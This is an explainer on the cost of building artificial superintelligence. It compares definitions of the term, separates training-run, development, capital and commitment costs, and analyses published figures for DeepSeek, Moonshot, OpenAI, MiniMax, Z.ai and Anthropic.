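# What it would cost to build artificial superintelligence: the estimates and how to judge them

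## What would a price for superintelligence measure?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers treat as the step before ASI, is AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build AGI or ASI. Founders, investors, journalists and researchers have estimated the cost at anywhere from a few billion dollars to trillions of dollars a year.

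Some of that spread comes from disagreement over how hard the problem is. Much of the rest arises because people who give figures may mean quite different machines by "ASI", and they use "cost" for at least five different sums.

### Different machines under one name

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach certain milestones, defines ASI as a system "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" and compares the system with individual people.

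*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher standard. Its ASI has to beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it has to finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper allows that such an ASI may be a collective of millions of copies of a model working at once. Its price would then have to include the chips that run the copies, most of which could be left out of the price of one very clever model.

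Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence, imagines a less finished system. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows very little and is eager to learn. Patel suggested that superintelligence would then be a mind that can learn every job in the economy, rather than one that already knows them all, and Sutskever agreed. On that definition, a good part of the expense of making the system competent comes after release, while it learns on the job, so the developer may spend less before release. Sutskever also has other reasons for expecting a modest budget.

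Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, foresees ASI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive, according to Fortune (2024). He has also named some very large sums. But no one has a scale for measuring "10,000 times smarter", so it is hard to say what the money would have to buy.

The definition of AGI also varies. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at the level of the median person. The AI Futures Project has used it for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is only slightly below what others call ASI. A reader of the project's blog objected that it had not defined "virtually", which matters for cost because the last few per cent of tasks may well be the expensive ones.

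*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that did all the work at fifty times the cost of human labour would not qualify, and its developer would have to keep spending to make it cheaper.

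Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?* contrasts this usage with the older, hypothetical sense. A US federal budget figure for "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with ASI.

### The basic terms

*Compute* is the processing work that AI chips do or, loosely, the chips themselves. It is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The Nvidia H800 chip can perform just under a thousand trillion FLOP a second at its peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes this chip in its estimates for two Chinese companies. A large training run keeps thousands of such chips busy for weeks or months.

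*Training* is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers, using a lot of data, until it performs well. The *final training run* is the computation that produces the model a company releases. *Inference* is running the trained model to answer requests. A company stops paying to train a given model once training ends, but its inference bill grows with every customer.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, which rises as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year over the past decade, and cite work suggesting sixfold for recent models. At threefold, a result that takes $9 billion of compute today would take $1 billion in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A price therefore needs a date as well as a definition. They also estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year,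 so the largest budgets have gone up while the cost of any fixed result has come down.

### Five sums that people call "the cost"

| What "the cost" may mean | One-off or yearly | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run | One-off, over weeks or months | The laboratory |
| Total development cost: everything spent to reach a capability, including experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the final run | One-off in principle, though it builds up over years | The laboratory, from revenue and investors' money |
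| Capital expenditure on one computing cluster | One-off purchase that serves for several years | Often a cloud company or its lenders, who recover the money in rent |
| A company's spending commitments | A total of future payments, some stretching over 20 years | The laboratory, provided its revenue and investors hold up |
| The whole world's investment in AI | Yearly flow | Cloud companies above all, then businesses, governments and consumers |

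Even for existing models, total development cost far exceeds the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, a tenth of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute that year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data generation and other research, and the $5 billion excludes salaries. The total also depends on the starting date. Because work on one model contributes to the next, an accountant pricing ASI could start counting from the project's first experiment or from the company's founding.

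Company accounts do not settle what a price for superintelligence would measure, because they combine the costs of research and of serving customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, a report on the company's share-sale prospectus. That money paid for both training and running models.

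Capital expenditure is money spent on buying chips and building data centres. A *cluster* is a large group of chips wired together to work on one job, and the laboratory that uses it often does not own it. In a deal called Big Sky, for example, a company created for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. In October 2026 Broadcom announced a further deal worth $63 billion. Adding the $35 billion borrowed for Big Sky to the rent Anthropic pays would count the same chips twice.

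Analysts usually attribute part of a cluster's cost to a single model by calculating its *amortised cost*. They spread the capital expenditure over the years the chips are in service and charge each training run or other use for its share. Amortised cost is the right figure for comparing models, but it understates the money needed by a newcomer who cannot rent and has to raise the price of the whole cluster before training anything.

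Commitments add up to much larger totals, which are also hard to interpret. OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). By December its commitments to suppliers came to more than $730 billion, including about $300 billion for data centres that Oracle is building and OpenAI will pay for over roughly five years from 2027. Many of those sums are upper limits, according to the German article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026).

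Four published totals for Anthropic's commitments, drawn from successive versions of its IPO prospectus, range from $417 billion to roughly $800 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gave $518 billion in obligations over the coming years. Bloomberg, as cited by the Hindustan Times, gave $417 billion in agreements signed since the end of 2025, and the Wall Street Journal gave around $450 billion for cloud contracts. The blogger thezvi quoted the Journal in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* but put the total at roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably differ because they include different leases, optional purchases and planned orders. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but the totals are still a poor measure of what ASI costs, because they also cover the computing that will answer customers' requests for years, which the customers pay for.

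World investment is the largest of the five and the furthest from any one project. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast that AI spending would reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, up 47% in a year. That includes $1.43 trillion for infrastructure, which includes devices, and about $33 billion for AI models, according to the firm's table in Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half.

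Journalists do combine these categories. *The god in the machine*, a June 2025 explainer in The Week, reported that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had "dedicated" more than $1 trillion to developing AGI. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a sum that large makes sense only if it includes data centres, some of them still planned, that will also be used for many other things.

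### An invented example

Suppose a cloud company builds a $40 billion cluster for a laboratory. The chips last five years, so each year of the cluster costs $8 billion (ignoring electricity and the cloud company's profit). The final training run uses a quarter of the chips for three months, which is one-sixteenth of a year's capacity, or $500 million.

Over the two years before release, the experiments, the failed runs and the final run use a quarter of the cluster, which costs $4 billion. Staff and data cost another $1 billion, so development costs $5 billion in total. The model sells well, and the laboratory signs contracts for $500 billion of computing over the next ten years.

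A reporter could now write that the model cost $500 million, or $5 billion, or that it took a $40 billion machine, or that the laboratory is spending $500 billion in pursuit of ASI. The reporter could document each figure, though the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The $500 million omits the experiments the laboratory used to choose which run to do. The $500 billion covers a decade of serving customers and includes models that nobody has designed yet. Comparing it with Gartner's yearly total would require converting it to $50 billion a year.

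### Nothing to check a figure against

A forecast of what a bridge will cost can be checked against the final bill. Some of the numbers behind a price for ASI can be checked too. When a laboratory sells shares to the public, its prospectus shows whether outsiders had estimated its compute bill correctly. But no one can check an estimate of how much compute spending would produce superintelligence, because no one has built it.

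Sutskever told Patel that the discussion is about systems "that we don't know how to build", and that he expects present methods to go some distance and then peter out. Genewein and colleagues are more open to continued scaling, but they describe four possible routes from AGI to ASI: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Each would cost a different amount. They call forecasts that extend past a change of algorithm "quite vacuous".

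People might still disagree about the price of ASI after it arrives, because there is no universally agreed technical threshold for it, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Taken literally, this would rule out a machine that people could still beat at a single task. Two analysts could therefore examine the same system and the same accounts and disagree about whether anyone had yet paid for ASI.

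## How is the cost of training one model worked out?

Outsiders can estimate what a company spent on the final training run of an existing model, though nobody can check a price for superintelligence. Many of the larger forecasts scale up such estimates. The best-known arguments that powerful AI can be cheap also rely on final-run figures, most of them from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

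### From FLOP to dollars

The usual method starts with the number of FLOP in the run. Dividing it by the speed at which a chip actually works gives the chip-hours, and multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly price gives dollars. Denain and Wu write this as one formula:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. *Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that is used for useful arithmetic. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

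Denain and Wu use the H800 chip's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At a utilisation of 0.25, each chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, then takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 50,000 chips would finish it in a little over three months.

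| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 0.15 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| Utilisation 0.25 | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| Utilisation 0.35 | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

The same run can therefore cost from about $120 million to $560 million. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the extreme corners of the table are unlikely but possible. If the developer uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, an H800 reaches 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and the middle estimate drops to about $147 million, provided utilisation doesn't fall.

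Actual rents give some support to the price range. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the cloud company RunPod's prices on 28 April 2026 as $2.49 or $2.69 an hour for an H100, depending on the type. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800 but faster connections. These are on-demand prices for customers who can leave at any time, and a company that reserves thousands of chips for a year may well pay less.

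Utilisation is harder to estimate, especially for *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. The chips spend most of this stage generating the attempts, which uses a much lower share of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 for this stage in the main text of their article, but 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix. If all 10²⁶ FLOP were used for reinforcement learning, the bill at $2 an hour would be $1.1 billion at a utilisation of 0.05 and $5.6 billion at 0.01. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to cost unless the developer also discloses how the work was divided between the stages.

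Companies seldom publish the FLOP count. For *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, analysts often use a rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token. *Parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the word fragments the model reads. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and only those count as active. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a thirtieth of the run in the example above.

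The leading American companies rarely publish parameter or token counts for their best models, so analysts have to infer the training FLOP from the size of the cluster and how long the company used it. These estimates can be far off. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute have typically been too high.

Cost rises in proportion to the number of FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run a hundred times larger, at 10²⁸ FLOP, would cost about $22 billion and occupy 1.3 million H800s for a year. The hard part of estimating the cost of superintelligence is knowing how many FLOP its training would take.

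### Owned chips, rented chips and staff

The formula charges for chips as if the developer rented them by the hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues compared that approach with two others in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023 and focused on 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at release.

The preferred method in "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" is to add the amortised cost of hardware to the cost of energy. It starts from the purchase price of a chip, multiplies it by about 1.6 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplies the result by about 1.2 to cover the network between servers, so a chip in a working cluster costs roughly twice what it costs alone. The method then assumes that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, which leaves it worth about 72% of its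 price after a year. The training run is charged for the value the hardware loses during the run.

Suppose a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and the network. Under the paper's formula, it loses about $1.84 of value per hour of training, and electricity adds a little to the cost. The total is close to the $2 rent in the example above, though the gap between owning and renting changes with the market.

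Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, complicate the method because Google rents them out but does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues had to guess a price from the estimated cost of making a chip and the prices of comparable chips, and arrived at a little over $5,000 each.

Cottier and colleagues' cloud method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price at the time. It is simpler and gives totals about twice as high on average. They think those totals are too high for the largest models, since the developers mostly own their hardware or have private agreements with a cloud company.

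The remaining method covers the full cost of developing a model, including experiments and research staff pay. It takes much more work, so they applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that development used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. For staff, they counted the contributors listed in each model's paper, assumed most had worked on the model only part-time, and priced a full-time year at a median of $330,000, including shares in the company.

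Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Excluding company shares given to staff lowers the staff portion to between 19% and 33% and raises the hardware portion to between 61% and 76%.

The staff estimate is the least certain of the three. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because Google listed 941 contributors, compared with OpenAI's 284 for GPT-4, and partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying these shares to future models. Their totals leave out the cost of acquiring data and of the data-centre buildings.

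GPT-4's cost differs under each approach. The final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Amortised hardware for the model's whole development cost $90 million, not including staff pay. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to a later CTV News report on DeepSeek. His figure fits the whole-development estimate far better than the $40 million estimate for the final run.

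### The dearest runs so far

Between 2016 and 2023 the amortised cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The choice of method affects the estimated cost of one model a good deal but hardly changes the trend. Excluding models Google trained on TPUs raised the growth rate to about threefold a year.

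Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million and projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That date is less than a month away, and the published estimates are below $1 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. The estimate assumes 246 million hours on H100 chips, or about $2 per chip-hour, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $25 million, a twentieth of the total, which is within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for energy. Epoch started from what was known about the training of an earlier model, Grok 3, and assumed how far xAI had scaled up. The chip-hours are also an estimate, and an error in them would cause a proportional error in the cost.

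Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch's database. After inflation, that cost grew roughly tenfold in the little over three years between GPT-4 and July 2026, which is a doubling each year. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have multiplied it by about 18.

The 2.4-fold rate therefore fits the years up to 2023, but costs have grown more slowly since, at least for the runs that outsiders could estimate. A company may have done a billion-dollar run whose cost outsiders can't estimate. But anyone who projects the cost of superintelligence by extending the old trend should explain why growth would return to it.

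### Renting time and building the machine

The purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was twenty times the amortised cost of the final training run. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price was generally ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

The dollar gap between the cost of a training run and the money needed up front becomes very large as systems grow. Suppose a laboratory needs $27 billion of chips, servers and networking, plus $15 billion of buildings, power supply and cooling. If the cost of the computing equipment is spread over three years, a four-month training run accounts for a ninth of it, or $3 billion. Someone still has to raise the full $42 billion before the run can start.

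A laboratory that needs such a machine must either build it or sign a contract long enough for another company to borrow the money and build it, because no cloud company keeps one idle for a four-month, $3 billion rental. Construction takes many months, so the laboratory has to commit well before anyone knows whether the training run will work.

In forecasts of superintelligence, the gap between the cost of a training run and the cost of the system affects who could pay. At the ratio in this example, a $100 billion run would need a $1.4 trillion system. The ratio is lower for longer runs. If the run in the example lasted a year instead of four months, it would use up $9 billion of the equipment's value, and the system would cost less than five times as much as the run.

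### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known low figure comes from DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In its December 2024 report on the V3 model, it put the cost of training at $5.576 million. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, and many readers took the figure as the cost of building such a model from scratch.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours, and multiplied the chip-hours by $2. heise online's *DeepSeek* explains that the $2 was a hypothetical rent. Buying the chips at an invented price of $50,000 each, including server and network, would have cost about $100 million.

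DeepSeek said that its figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.) *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an analysis in the Interconnects newsletter, objected that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a note that the objection applied mostly to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had said that the costs were not the full picture.

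The $5.576 million also excludes salaries. If a developer had trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation, the figure would exclude that model's cost too.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's resources were far higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to estimate a realistic cost. In its report on that analysis, heise online wrote that DeepSeek was said to have access to tens of thousands of AI chips and that the $5.6 million was probably only a small part of the total. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for the whole V3 project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Those estimates are much less precise than DeepSeek's figure because they depend on guesses about what the company owned and how much of it was used for V3.

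*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." He complained instead about American bans on shipments of advanced chips.

### Was the figure accurate?

The figure of 2.788 million chip-hours appears plausible for the final run. The rule of thumb gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 0.33 with 16-bit numbers or 0.22 with 8-bit ones. Both are within the range that Denain and Wu use for any competent developer.

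*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result from general formulas for the compute a model needs. The formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost of $2.9 million was lower than DeepSeek's because the calculation assumed cheaper computing. If DeepSeek had been hiding a much larger run, there should have been a large gap between the calculated and reported chip-hours.

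Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of comparable or lower performance, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3. The gap startled people and led some commentators to doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but most of it follows from the design. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its own, about an eleventh as many. The two models learned from similar amounts of text.

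Other developers have reported training runs of the same order of magnitude. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b and about 6 million H200 hours for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. The table below prices every run at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour per chip. The comparison is rough because the chips differ in speed and the hours cover different stages of training.

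| Model | What the hours cover | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and some data, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning stage only | 258,000 | $0.52 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | Training | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Official training run | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | Training | About 6 million | $12 million |
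| Llama 3.1 405B | Training | 30.84 million | $62 million |
| Grok 4 | Training, as estimated by Epoch AI | 246 million | $492 million |

DeepSeek's training run was hard to repeat despite its low price. Interconnects credits DeepSeek with engineering that only three to five other laboratories in the world had done well. A newcomer without such a team could spend the same $5.576 million on the same chip-hours and get a much worse model.

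### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, came out in January 2025 and helped set off a fall in technology shares. Its training cost, $294,000, appeared only in September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature. According to CTV News, the January version did not include the figure.

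*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer report, breaks down the cost using the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1-Zero, a preliminary version, took 101,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s and cost $202,000. Creating training data took 5,000 chip-hours and cost $10,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours and cost $82,000.

All of that work started from V3, which had already learned most of what R1 knows. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The two official figures add up to $5.87 million, and R1's own training is only 5% of that. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a smaller model, using older A100 chips, before the full-size runs, and the breakdown doesn't list those experiments.

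Some coverage presented the figure as the price of the whole model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with a 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. The two sums are hardly comparable, because the $294,000 was the rent for a late stage of training on top of an existing model, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of far larger models that nobody had built.

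The Chinese company MiniMax reported the same type of cost for its M1 model, $0.53 million. That covers three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800 GPUs but not the earlier pre-training.

### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CNBC reported that it cost $4.6 million to train, citing one source familiar with the matter, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The report did not give the number of chip-hours or the hourly price.

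It is also unclear what the sum covers. CNBC reported it for K2 Thinking, while The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gives it as the cost of training "the Kimi K2 model", which could mean the earlier base model. The sum could therefore exclude the reasoning stage, or cover only that stage and leave out nearly all the rest of the training.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, took questions about it on Reddit a few days later. He said the $4.6 million "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments", according to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025). He neither confirmed the figure nor offered another. Moonshot executives also said that the company used H800s and was "outnumbered" by its American rivals in high-end chips, according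 to *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (South China Morning Post, 2025).

The $4.6 million figure is at least plausible for one pre-training run. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) describes Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. K2.5 keeps the one-trillion-parameter design, with 32 billion parameters active at a time, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $6.5 million at 0.25 utilisation and $2 an hour, and between $3.5 million and $16 million across the full range. The $4.6 million is near the low end of that range, so it could be right and still cover only one part of the work that Yang described.

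### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek became less open about cost with its next large model. The abstract of the V3 report gave the 2.788 million chip-hours. The abstract, introduction and account of pre-training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the sizes of the models and the amount of text, but no chip-hours or price. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

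By the rule of thumb, that comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the figure for V3. At 0.25 utilisation and $2 an hour, the cost is about $22 million, with a full range of $12 million to $54 million. The same method gives $7.4 million for V3, about a third more than DeepSeek reported, so V4-Pro may well have cost less than $22 million if DeepSeek was as efficient as before.

Even this rough estimate depends on a guess about the chips. DeepSeek has not disclosed which hardware it used to train V4, according to Gizchina (2026), though Huawei has confirmed that V4 runs on its Ascend chips. Without knowing the type of chip, outsiders cannot estimate the peak speed, utilisation or rent with much confidence.

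The estimate also covers only pre-training. Afterwards, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the experts could do. Anyone adding up the cost would have to decide whether the experts count as part of the final run.

Pre-training was also repeatedly unstable. The model's errors would suddenly shoot up, and the team had to return to earlier saved versions and change the method. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attributes a delay of several months to what was probably a failed training run, and links the failure to the pressure on DeepSeek to prove that Chinese-made chips were good enough. If that account is right, DeepSeek paid for months of computing that would be missing from any figure for the final run.

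## What does a laboratory spend beyond the final training run?

Losing months of computing to a failed run, as DeepSeek seems to have done with V4, is a normal expense in AI development. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use on such failures and on the experiments before a final run. The evidence improved in 2026, when the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong and Anthropic sold shares on Nasdaq, because all three had to publish accounts.

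### Research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu compared how much MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the cost of each company's final training runs. The companies reported their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting each released model's FLOP into dollars.

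A company pays for a model's research some months before release, so the estimates match each period of spending with the models released over a period that starts a quarter later. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, for example, is matched with the models it released in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 spending is treated in much the same way.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
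|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax, and the two companies have different businesses in different countries, but both spent most of the money on things other than final training runs.

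The individual shares are much less certain than that. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulated trials, each with a different chip utilisation and hourly price, to see how much the results could vary. Within each trial they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because they think both depend mostly on the market at the time. Errors in one model's estimated cost therefore don't cancel out errors in another's.

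The share of MiniMax's compute spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Its final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the company's final-run compute spending for the year. Without the final runs of the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

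Z.ai reported the fees it paid to outside computing providers but not the cost of R&D on hardware it owned, so the true share may be a little lower than 12.3%. The share also depends on which months are counted. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI put Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the half-year before. Moving the spending period one quarter earlier could cut the total by about a third and so raise the share.

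OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so the $5 billion comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%. If OpenAI did not spread the cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

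GPT-4.5 accounts for much of the estimated $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges, 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $370 million. Using all the lowest values gives $130 million and using all the highest gives $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

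The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because they fail, wait in queues and need debugging. Suppose a dollar spent on OpenAI's final runs bought twice as many useful FLOP as a dollar spent on its experiments. Final runs would then account for 17.5% of the useful FLOP with 9.6% of the money. Anyone converting a FLOP forecast into a development budget needs to know which share to use.

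Across these companies, R&D compute cost roughly four to ten times as much as final training runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a much lower multiple, 1.2 to 4, for the compute behind a single model such as GPT-4. The company-wide multiple is higher partly because it also covers research on future models and on ideas that led nowhere. Applying the company-wide multiples to the $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 gives about $25 million to $58 million, at the lower end of the outside estimates for that project.

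The multiple may not hold for a far larger system. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP might cost $22 billion, and ten times that would be $220 billion of research compute. A laboratory planning such a run could afford very few experiments near full size, so the multiple might fall. It could also rise, if superintelligence needs methods that nobody has found yet. MiniMax's higher share would fit the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell.

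### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is much larger than MiniMax or Z.ai and has published the most detailed accounts of any leading American AI laboratory. They appeared on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November.

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026. The company discloses how much it cost to serve paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used that figure to estimate the rest.

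| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of the total | about 51% | about 66% |

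Anthropic therefore spent more on training, research and internal use in six months than OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024. The last dollar figure in each column is the remainder after subtracting the others, so an error in the estimate for free users would change it. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers.

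Anthropic does not report what its final training runs cost either. If their share was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, Anthropic spent about $570 million to $1.3 billion on them in the half-year, spread over several models. The other $4.6 billion or more would have gone to experiments, data, failed runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

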